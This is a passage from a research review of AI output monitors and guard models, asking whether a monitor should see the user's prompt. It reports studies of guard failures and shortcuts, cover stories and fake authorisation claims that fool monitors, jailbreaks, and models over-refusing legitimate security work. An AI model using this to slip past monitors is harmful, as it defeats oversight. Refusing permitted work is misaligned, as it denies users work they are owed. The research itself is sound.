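Scores also depended on how the context was added. Simply joining the conversation and the message into one text gave lower scores on seven of the eight sets than leaving the conversation out, partly because long conversations exceeded the model's length limit. The formal model allows for this kind of shortfall.

Menini and colleagues tested classifiers against two sets of labels, one from people who saw single tweets and one from people who also saw the thread. Their best classifier scored 0.89 on single tweets and about 0.77 when it read the thread as well. This gap is weak evidence against context, because the labels from single tweets are easier to imitate. The correlation between swear words and the label "abusive" was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it, so a classifier can match the single-tweet labels partly by detecting swear words. The higher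 score measures agreement with labels that people would often have changed if they had read the thread.

In the follow-up study, Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a post's score would change with context. It worked tolerably well from the post alone, and adding the parent post did not help. They then used the model to select 250 posts from the remaining two million, and clearly more of these were context-dependent than in a random sample of 250. An output-only monitor might therefore be able to identify which outputs need to be judged with their prompts, and send only those for review with the prompt included.

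### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. The distinction also applies to sentences. Someone who writes that a group of people are vermin uses the sentence, while someone who writes that a politician called them vermin and should resign only mentions it. Reporters, teachers, courts and victims of abuse all have to mention statements they would never make themselves.

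Mention differs from the parent-and-reply cases above because the text itself often contains the evidence that the writer is quoting. A monitor can therefore misjudge such text even when nothing is hidden from it.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech classifiers on 3,728 short cases, written so that none needs outside context to judge. Before a final clean-up, at least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of cases, but the classifiers mislabeled many of them. In one group of cases, the writer denounces hate while quoting it, for example by calling a quoted insult deeply hurtful. Two classifiers built on BERT, a standard language model of the time, flagged 73% and 67% of these as hateful, and Perspective flagged 84%. The classifiers did about as badly on denouncements that referred to the hate without quoting it. Perspective also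 flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use.

A fourth product, SiftNinja, flagged only 20% of the denouncements that quoted hate speech, but it also missed at least 90% of the plainest derogatory statements in the test. It flagged little counterspeech because it flagged very little of anything apart from slurs.

Real counterspeech is less extreme than these templates. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, paired hateful or false statements with replies that experts and social media users had written against them. The longest phrase shared by a statement and its reply averaged between three and four words. The researchers gave the classifier each text alone, so replies appeared without the statements they answered.

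| Classifier | Hate: counterspeech flagged | Hate: real hate missed | Misinformation: counterspeech flagged | Misinformation: real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-4 made more errors on replies that contained quotation marks, even though the marks should have helped it. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. For replies to hate speech, the rates were 29% and 7%, although those percentages imply that only about seven replies contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, and that the classifier reacts to the severity.

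Gligorić and colleagues then explained the distinction to GPT-4, added some worked examples and had it reason step by step. False alarms on counterspeech against hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. The classifier still saw one text at a time, so most of its false alarms on counterspeech against hate came from misreading the text rather than from missing context. They acknowledge that a monitor taught to allow quotation may also allow propaganda that someone has put in quotation marks.

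In ordinary Reddit replies, people seldom say that they are countering hate. A reply such as "you're a sick person" can be abuse or a rebuke, depending on the parent comment. When Yu and colleagues gave their classifier the parent comment as well as the reply, its F1 on counterspeech rose from 0.38 to 0.44. For a classifier with extra training on related data, adding the parent comment raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.53. Almost half of the errors that the parent comment fixed were cases where the reply alone had too little information, and another 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

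### Language models as moderators

Most of these experiments used classifiers that are now obsolete. Platforms increasingly use commercial moderation services or language models given a written policy, which raises the question of whether these newer systems make the same errors.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Jigsaw. All of the services let through too much hate that avoids slurs and obvious keywords, and they flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, with OpenAI and Amazon doing somewhat better than the others. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless, one older hate-speech filter flagged 8% of the examples and another 31%.

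*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), the most recent audit, reports the most discouraging results. It tested four guard models and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that Black, LGBTQ and female speakers have reclaimed. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system could have reached that accuracy by answering "reclaimed" every time. Only two systems did better, both after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed post. The test was a slightly unfair measure of WildGuard, because its developers built it to judge requests to an AI system, and here it had to treat standalone social media posts as requests.

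Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved GPT-4o, Gemma 2, OpenAI's moderation model and Google's ShieldGemma, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so some of that gain came from flagging less overall. The models' explanations changed more than their verdicts, repeating words from the definitions whether or not the model flagged the post.

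These results don't show how a moderator would perform if it could see the conversation. Definitions are instructions rather than conversational context, and no system in the audit saw who was speaking or what had come before. The language models tested were also well behind the best available by November 2026. Newer models may be much better at recognizing quotation, where the evidence is in the text, but they can't make the same improvement on posts that leave out who is speaking to whom.

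Even people from the relevant communities disagree about such posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels used in the audit from 21 Black, LGBTQ and female annotators. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Agreement on those questions was also low, at 0.18 and 0.15, so knowing the author's identity would not have resolved the disagreement. Interviews pointed to differences in personal history as a reason. Some of what looks like a monitor's error on reclaimed speech is therefore disagreement about the right answer, which more context would not remove.

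### What platforms' own figures can show

Platforms know far more about their mistakes than researchers do, but they publish little about the role of context. Meta made one of the more candid disclosures in January 2025, in a statement called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. The company said that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users posted, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

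That is a precision of 80% to 90%, and it implies a false alarm rate of at most about 0.2% (a fifth of 1%). A false alarm rate this low is compatible with that precision, as in the earlier base-rate example. The figure covers every kind of removal, so it does not show how many of the mistakes were misread quotations and how many were other errors, such as wrongly removed advertisements.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, gives reasons for each decision. In a case decided in January 2021, a user had posted a cynical remark about propaganda that was wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels. Facebook removed the post because it treated quoting such a figure as support unless the user said otherwise. The user told the Board that the post was meant to criticize Donald Trump's presidency, and friends' comments under the post fitted that account.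 The Board overturned the removal. A reviewer who read only the post would not have seen the user's explanation or the comments.

In December 2021 the Board decided a case about an Indigenous artist in North America. The artist had posted a picture of a traditional beaded belt about the abuse of Indigenous children in residential schools. Its title quoted a notorious phrase, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", and the accompanying text explained the work. Facebook's automated system flagged the post, a human reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal, even though the post contained all the context they needed. In a similar 2022 case, an Instagram account had explained in its caption that it was listing Arabic slurs to reclaim them, and Meta removed and restored the post twice.

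These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. The Board picks the cases it considers important, and a wrongful removal reaches it only if somebody complains. Appeal statistics have the same weakness on a larger scale, since they leave out users who don't appeal. They contain even less information about misses, because harmful posts that nobody noticed aren't counted. A reversal also doesn't show why the first decision was wrong, since the second reviewer may have seen more context, read the same text more carefully or applied a different rule. The raw counts can also be unreliable. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a fine of 2 million euros that Germany's Federal Office of Justice imposed on Facebook in 2019 for under-reporting complaints about illegal content.

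### How far posts resemble an assistant's answers

A prompt should explain more about an assistant's answer than a parent post explains about a forum reply. The assistant answers because of the prompt and usually does what it asks, while a forum user may ignore the parent post or respond to an earlier message. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that this often happens in Twitter threads. Hiding the prompt should therefore make an answer harder to judge than hiding the parent post makes a reply.

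Assistants probably also repeat other people's words much more often than Twitter users do. In a sample of 250 changed labels from the Twitter data, only about 1% changed because somebody was repeating another person's words. Assistants translate, summarise and classify other people's text all the time, and they often return the result without marking it as someone else's, as with the hateful leaflet in English. The closest evidence comes from one of the eight test sets, in which people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Adding the conversation raised F1 only slightly, from 0.748 to 0.765, but those were offensive remarks in casual chat, and the effect might be quite different for translations or instructions.

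The kind of harm also differs. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that toxicity belongs to an event in which an audience sees a norm broken and feels stress as a result, rather than to the text itself. On their account, an insult in Chinese doesn't harm a reader who knows no Chinese. This works well for insults but badly for instructions, because a recipe for a poison doesn't upset the person who asked for it, and the person it harms never reads it. The flip rates from Wikipedia and Twitter therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for such answers, which could be higher or lower.

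Also, no one in these experiments wrote a parent post to fool the moderator. The experiments provide evidence about the downsides of hiding context but not about the protection it offers, so they can help estimate *m*₀ and *m*₁ in the break-even rule but not *q*.

The work on use and mention applies most directly, because it concerns how a monitor handles text it can see in full. An assistant could begin a translation by stating that the original is a leaflet the user supplied, which would give the monitor some of the missing context. The monitor would then have to interpret that statement correctly, which the older classifiers often failed to do. It would also have to judge whether the statement is true, since a user who wants a new leaflet can ask the assistant to begin with the same line.

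## Guard models tested with and without the prompt

The simplest way to find out what the prompt adds is to run one guard model on the same exchanges with and without it. The AutoDefense experiments did this with Llama Guard, but only on attacks, so they could not measure the prompt's effect on false alarms. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless answers.

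### The same answers, judged twice

SEA-SafeguardBench tests guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For its general set, Tasawong and colleagues took 600 English exchanges from three existing safety datasets and had them translated into the other seven languages, for a total of 4,800 exchanges. Each prompt and each answer has its own label, so there are four possible pairings.

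| Prompt | Answer | Typical case | Exchanges in the general set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | An ordinary question, answered | 1,992 |
| Safe | Harmful | The model volunteers something dangerous | 16 |
| Harmful | Safe | The model refuses | 800 |
| Harmful | Harmful | The model complies | 1,992 |

Tasawong and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's guard model, label both the prompt and the answer. When it labelled the answer, they included the prompt in one run and left it out in the other.

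Hiding the prompt made little difference for answers to safe prompts. Among safe answers to harmful prompts, the share that Llama Guard wrongly flagged after classifying the prompt as harmful fell from 4% to 1%. Among harmful answers to harmful prompts, the share that it passed as safe after classifying the prompt as harmful rose from 16% to 26%. Even with the prompt visible, it had classified both the prompt and the answer as safe in another 25% of these cases, so it was already missing 41% of the harmful answers.

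Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard uses a harmful prompt as a shortcut, flagging the answer because of the prompt instead of analysing the answer itself. This explains the false alarms well, but the extra misses could instead have occurred because hiding the prompt removed information the guard needed.

The published percentages can be used to test the two explanations roughly. Llama Guard recognised the prompt as harmful in 71% of the exchanges where both texts were harmful. Within that group, it missed 23% of the answers with the prompt and 37% without it. On safe answers to prompts it had recognised as harmful, its false alarm rate was about 7% with the prompt and about 2% without it.

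Removing the prompt changed Llama Guard's results in much the same way as raising its threshold for flagging an answer would. If the guard's scores for safe and harmful answers follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart with the prompt and 2.5 without it. Rounding in the percentages could account for most of that difference. The prompt therefore seems to have made Llama Guard more likely to flag an answer without making it better at telling harmful answers from safe ones.

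This favours the shortcut explanation, and it also suggests that an operator who hid the prompt could recover many of the lost detections by lowering the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues did not test this, but they found that Llama Guard 3 had its best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

However, the benchmark was unlikely to show a large loss of information. It consists of single requests, and Tasawong and colleagues point out that the harm in such exchanges is usually evident from the answer. It probably has few cases like the translated leaflet, where only the prompt shows whether the exchange is harmful. It also contains almost no harmful answers to safe prompts. The general set has 16, but these are just two English exchanges, each repeated in eight languages. A second set, on cultural taboos, adds many more only if "sensitive" prompts count as safe and "sensitive"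 answers count as harmful.

Meta trained Llama Guard to judge answers within a conversation, so an answer with no prompt is an unfamiliar input. Some of the extra misses may also come from this unfamiliarity.

### Guards that judge the question

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) measured the shortcut more directly. Their guard reads the prompt and then scores an answer token by token as the model writes it. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so the prompt could not show which was which. After ordinary training on 478,532 answers, the guard judged both answers correctly in 13.9% of pairs. Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs, and a guard that looked only at the prompt would never get both right, because it would give the two answers the same verdict.

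The failure comes from the training data. About 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from their first token, so the guard could do well in training by deciding from the prompt before reading any of the answer.

Lenin and colleagues kept the prompt anyway, because whether a reply such as "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on the request. They trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 further answers, pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one written for the same prompt. They then averaged the weights of the copy and the original. Across six public test sets, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 and average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. The largest gains came on two sets of mostly safe answers, many of them to harmful-sounding prompts.

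These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lenin and colleagues used the guard's errors on the same six sets to decide what corrective data to write. Still, the experiment shows that training can weaken the shortcut even when the guard sees the prompt. They did not test a version without the prompt, so it is unclear whether hiding it would have worked as well.

Other guards have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested for "prompt leakage", where the prompt sways a verdict that should be about the answer. Verdicts changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, and in 6% for the researchers' own guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each account for the wording of the answer. Guards with separate templates for judging prompts and answers largely avoided the problem. A changed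 verdict isn't always worse, though. The verdict on the leaflet, for example, should change with the prompt.

An output-only guard would avoid this shortcut but could still learn others from the answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that common training sets contain almost no refusals that are also harmful, so a guard may learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe.

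### How well the prompt predicts the label

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how much a guard could gain from this shortcut on two popular datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Both contain questions with answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The paper used AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC does not depend on how common harmful items are.

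The scoring method was much simpler than a guard model. An encoder, a language model used here only for this step, turned each text into a list of numbers. The score depended on whether that list was closer to the average for safe items or for unsafe ones. Kadadekar ran this with four encoders, first on the full datasets and then on matched subsets that kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe answer.

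| Dataset | Prompt alone, full data | Prompt alone, matched | Answer alone, matched | Prompt and answer, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 | 0.591–0.622 | 0.558–0.610 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 | 0.670–0.738 | 0.615–0.705 |

On the full data, a scorer that read only the prompt could predict fairly well whether the answer was harmful. This is a serious confound for tests that remove the prompt. If a guard has learned which prompts tend to go with harmful answers, hiding the prompt will lower its score on these datasets even when the prompt gives no information about what the answer contains. Matching removes the confound by reducing the prompt's predictive value to chance or close to it.

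With matched prompts, the answer alone beat the prompt and answer together for every encoder on both datasets, by 0.012 to 0.069. This is weak evidence for hiding the prompt. The scorer blends the two texts into one list of numbers and has no good way to relate the question to the answer, so a prompt that appears on both sides of a pair is mostly noise. In the terms of the formal model, the result shows that a crude exchange monitor falls well short of an ideal one, but not that an ideal monitor would gain nothing from the prompt. On a third dataset, Aegis 2.0, which Kadadekar did not match by prompt, one of the four encoders did better with the prompt included.

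Matching also removes information that a monitor could legitimately use. If harmful prompts lead to harmful answers more often, a monitor should rate the answers to them as more likely to be harmful. How much more likely depends on how often the model it protects complies with such prompts, and the rate in a training set may be very misleading.

### Harmful prompts, mostly harmless answers

For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 exchanges. The prompts already had labels from their source datasets. A language model labelled the answers, and two people checked a sample of 1,050. The prompt and answer labels matched in only 50.46% of exchanges.

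This figure makes the prompt look less informative than it was. About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful, so agreement could not have been much above 51% even if every harmful answer had followed a malicious prompt. The published totals imply that about 97% of them did, and that roughly 7% of the answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with about 0.2% of the answers to benign ones. Harmful answers were therefore nearly thirty times as likely after a malicious prompt.

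Part of that link comes from how the labels were defined. The labelling model had to decide whether the answer complied with a malicious intent, which a benign prompt rarely expresses. The prompt labels also cover two different things, requests for harmful content and attempts at prompt injection.

A Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), labelled prompts and answers independently and found a looser connection between them. It examined 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, using prompts that annotators had written to cover four kinds of harm. Of the 141 harmful answers, 32 (23%) followed prompts labelled safe. Of those 32 answers, 29 were in the lowest of three harmful grades and none were in the highest.

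How well a prompt predicts a harmful answer also depends on which model answers. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. A guard trained on a compliant model's answers will therefore rely too much on the prompt when it protects a model that usually refuses.

The refusal rate also affects how to read the result for Llama Guard 3. In SEA-SafeguardBench's general set, harmful answers to harmful prompts outnumber safe ones by about five to two. If the 10-point rise in the miss rate and 3-point fall in the false alarm rate apply to that set, hiding the prompt adds about 199 misses and removes 24 false alarms. If instead 93% of answers to harmful prompts were safe, as in the exchanges collected by Mishra and colleagues, hiding the prompt would add 7 misses and remove 28 false alarms per 1,000 answers.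 It would then be worthwhile, even with no attackers, as long as a miss was less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on full exchanges and tested them with and without the answer. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.052 when it read only the prompt, barely above the 0.036 expected from guessing, and 0.885 when it read the answer too. These scores measure how much the answer adds to the prompt. An output-only monitor reads only the answer, and Mishra and colleagues never tested that condition, so we don't know whether Llama Guard would have scored as well without the prompt or far worse.

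Llama Guard's score of 0.052 also shows that withholding text from a guard trained on it can give misleading results. The other four classifiers, fine-tuned on the same exchanges, scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone, so the prompts did contain useful evidence that Llama Guard could not use without the answer. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. A guard trained only on answers might also do better, so the extra misses in SEA-SafeguardBench may overstate what such a guard would lose without the prompt.

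### What a clean comparison would need

None of these studies trained one guard on exchanges and an otherwise identical guard on answers alone. Kadadekar's scorers come closest but are too simple to represent guard models. Anthropic's 2025 output monitor was designed to work without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared the system containing it with their exchange monitor, but the exchange monitor was also a larger model than the output monitor. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to run a controlled comparison between monitors that read only the prompt and monitors that also read the answer.

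In a clean experiment, researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same collection of exchanges, one on prompts and answers together and the other on the answers alone. They would use the same labels and amount of training for both, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They could also train a copy with the prompt included in only half of its examples, so that neither format is unfamiliar. Testing this copy with and without the prompt would show how much of the loss in SEA-SafeguardBench came from unfamiliar input. Training a copy only on prompts would show how far the labels can be predicted from the composition of the data.

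The test set would need some exchanges with the same prompt but different answers, like HaloGuard's twins, to catch guards that judge the question instead of the answer. It would also need exchanges with the same answer but different prompts, as in the leaflet example. The second kind matters most here, because any difference between the correct verdicts must come from the prompt, and none of the studies above was built around such exchanges. Since both kinds are artificial, the researchers would also need a sample of ordinary traffic to find out how often such cases occur.

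Artificial pairs can give away the label through style or length. In an early version of HaloGuard's corrective data, the safe and unsafe examples in each pair came from different models. Accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the public test sets improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think this was partly because the guard had learned to recognise each model's style. On the matched PKU-SafeRLHF data, Kadadekar got an AUC of 0.595 from answer length alone. The two answers in a pair should therefore come from the same model and be about equally long.

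People who have read the whole exchange should label it, because labels based on the answer alone would favour the output-only guard. Several people should label each exchange, since readers in the moderation studies often disagreed for reasons unrelated to context.

The researchers should then set each guard's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, say 1%, and compare the miss rates. If both guards use the default threshold of 0.5, one that just flags answers more readily could be mistaken for one that detects harm better or worse, as may have happened with Llama Guard 3. Some of the test answers should come from models that supplied none of the training data, because models differ widely in which prompts they give in to.

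Such an experiment would not have to be very large. If the two guards disagree on 15% of harmful exchanges and their miss rates differ by five percentage points, about 470 harmful exchanges would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The exchanges would have to be independent, so translations of the same exchange could not be counted separately. For example, the 800 safe answers to harmful prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench's general set come from only 100 English originals.

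## Dual-use answers and what a stated purpose can tell a monitor

In most of those tests, the answer itself showed whether it was harmful. Dual-use answers are harder to judge because they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The same list of cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed could be a safety lesson for new hotel staff or a step in someone's plan to hurt a neighbour.

The prompt can add several kinds of evidence. The user may state a purpose, such as writing a safety course, or ask for more detail than a safety course would need. If a company has built a product on the model, the company's standing instructions describe the setting, such as a training site for cleaners. Earlier turns may reveal a larger aim, as when someone mentions that a former partner is away until Sunday and then asks about locks.

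Some of this evidence survives when the prompt is hidden, and some of it is easy to fake. The response shows how much detail the user received, so hiding the prompt removes little of that evidence. The setting is fairly reliable because users can't normally edit a company's standing instructions, although a malicious person could set up such a product themselves. A stated purpose is the easiest to fake because it takes one sentence and nobody checks it.

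### What a stated purpose is worth

The case for judging outputs alone is that a text's danger depends on what its reader can do with it. Working instructions for a poison are just as dangerous if the poisoner claimed to be a toxicologist. On this view, a monitor gains almost nothing from reading the claim and might be misled by it.

A stated professional purpose tells a monitor little about whether the person asking is malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 people who ask a question are malicious, and that 60% of honest askers and 50% of malicious ones state a professional purpose. Then 5,940 honest people and 50 malicious ones state one, which lowers the chance that such a person is malicious from 1% to 50 in 5,990, or about 0.83%. If every malicious asker learned to state a purpose, the chance would rise to 100 in 6,040, or about 1.66%, and the claim would be slight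 evidence of malice.

The same calculation works for other evidence.

| What the monitor learns | Share of honest askers | Share of malicious askers | Chance of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1% |
| A professional purpose | 60% | 50% | 0.83% |
| A professional purpose, once every malicious asker states one | 60% | 100% | 1.66% |
| A verified professional account | 30% | 1% | 0.03% |
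| A plainly harmful aim | 0.01% | 10% | 91% |

A fall from 1% to 0.83% rarely changes what an operator should do. With no information about purpose, blocking the answer inconveniences 99 honest people for every malicious one it stops. The ratio is about 119 to one among people who state a purpose and 79 to one among those who don't. An operator should therefore treat the two groups differently only if they consider a miss between 79 and 119 times as bad as a false alarm.

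Real users may state a purpose much less often than in this example. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students sent to language models during an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers searched the requests for phrases such as "blue team" and "authorized", and the paper's reported refusal rates imply that only 5% or 6% contained one. If half of malicious askers claimed authorisation and only 6% of honest ones did, the claim would raise the chance that an asker was malicious from 1% to about 8%.

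The models did treat such claims as suspicious. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group to remove the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claim, rather than the task, accounted for most of the difference. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten.

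Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to understand authorisation, which it was for the students. But a model whose users are mostly strangers could be right to become more suspicious, if liars claim authorisation more often than honest people do. The study can't settle this because it had no malicious users. It also tested models from 2024 and measured their own refusals, not a monitor's verdicts. A newer model errs in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

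### What the monitor loses without the prompt

As with the leaflet, the case for showing the prompt is that a monitor that sees only the output has to treat the hotel trainer and the poisoner alike. It also misses the strongest evidence in the table, a plainly stated harmful aim. Few malicious users are careless enough to state one, but when one is stated it is usually real, because honest users have no reason to invent it.

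Several benchmarks measure how much context matters by varying it while keeping the request fixed. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with a safe context and an unsafe one. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on who sends it, who receives it and what norms apply. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large and statistically significant effect on their verdicts.

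Models also used the context, though imperfectly. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven models agree with the majority human verdict 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. A model that ignored the context would give both versions of a request the same verdict, so it would score 50% if the human verdict always changed with the context. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people especially in the safe contexts.

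These contexts were true by design, whereas a real monitor usually gets its context from a user who might be lying. CASE-Bench therefore shows the value of reliable context, which is closer to the verified account in the table than to the stated purpose.

Users have less reason to lie about their own vulnerability. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) found that, for personal advice on subjects such as health and finance, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances gave the same answers higher safety ratings than evaluators who did. A monitor without the prompt is likely to miss harm to the person asking for such advice.

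Earlier turns in a conversation are harder to interpret. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from a public computer-security forum to eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, they began each of 50 ambiguous questions with an invented history in which the assistant had either refused the same request twice or accepted it twice. The models complied fully 75% of the time without a history, 58% after the refusals and 81% after the acceptances.

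The invented histories contained no new information about the user's aims, so the models were following precedent. In a smaller control with 20 requests, compliance was 42% after refusals and 68% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task. A monitor built from a similar model might be influenced in the same way, and seeing the earlier turns would then make its judgments worse.

Another experiment used conversations that did reveal where the user was heading. The user asked for an explanation, asked whether the task was feasible, then requested a limited demonstration and finally another version. Across 75 requests, full compliance fell from 74% to 57%. The totals imply that it fell by about 21 percentage points on ambiguous and high-risk requests, where there was more reason for concern, but also by 9.5 points on benign ones.

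Some of the new refusals drew on the earlier dialogue. Yang and colleagues found references to it in 57 of the 105 answers that changed from compliance to refusal, but in only 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. However, the larger aim may not explain the whole change, because two of the eight models became more compliant and the final message had a different format from the direct request.

### Training the model to give safer answers

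A developer can avoid some of these decisions by changing what the model writes. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with safe-completions, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes. OpenAI had trained the earlier model o3 to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. When asked about igniting a small firework charge from a distance, o3 gave full technical details for one wording but refused another that asked for the same information.

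Safe-completion training scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. Detailed instructions that seriously break the rules get a reward of 0, however useful they are. A fully safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.6, while a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can, often by giving general information without the details needed to act on it.

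Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, as well as GPT-5 and o3. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had another model grade the answers. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. Other differences between GPT-5 and o3 may explain some of that gain, but the matched pair also showed an improvement on dual-use prompts, along with a small decline in safety on openly malicious requests for help with illicit activity.

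On a harder test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two matched models were about equally safe, but the one with the new training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers, 15% carried moderate or high potential harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new matched model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%.

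In the paper's "output-centric" approach, the models that score safety and helpfulness during training read both the prompt and the answer, so the approach doesn't support hiding the prompt from a monitor. An output-only monitor also couldn't enforce OpenAI's policy that the model must refuse when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

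The training may still make output-only monitoring easier. A model that usually leaves out operational detail produces fewer answers that are acceptable to give a professional but dangerous to give anyone else. The monitor could then look mainly for such detail, which is visible in the output. The benefit disappears when a jailbreak defeats the training.

### Classifiers that infer intent

A monitor can read the prompt without relying on the purpose stated there. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to infer the user's actual intent before deciding whether the prompt was harmful. They selected 1,275 prompts on which earlier classifiers had been unsure. Annotators read each prompt alone, described the user's intent in a sentence and gave a harm label.

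The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in several ways and measured its F1 on five public test sets. The untrained model averaged 0.749. Training on the annotators' descriptions and labels raised the average to 0.792. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and accurate descriptions of intent, reached 0.836. The best general-purpose model they tested, GPT-5.4, scored 0.815, and the best existing guard scored 0.809.

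Only part of this gain came from rewarding accurate descriptions. A version that also had to describe the intent, but was rewarded only for the format and the label, scored 0.818. Also rewarding accurate descriptions raised the average by 0.018 but lowered F1 on two of the five test sets.

The remaining mistakes show why intent is hard to use. When the classifier was trained only on the annotators' examples, 69% of its errors on one adversarial test set were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because its description of the intent repeated the user's cover story. About 30% of its errors, including some on dual-use requests, remained under all three of the more advanced methods that Ferrao and colleagues examined. People also found the task hard. On prompts that more than one person labelled, their agreement about harm, corrected for chance, was only 0.55 out of 1.

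These classifiers never read an answer, so the results don't show how much inferring intent would improve a verdict on a dual-use answer. The results do suggest that a monitor shown the prompt should be required to infer the user's aim itself, and that even then a good cover story will sometimes fool it.

### Specialists whom monitors block

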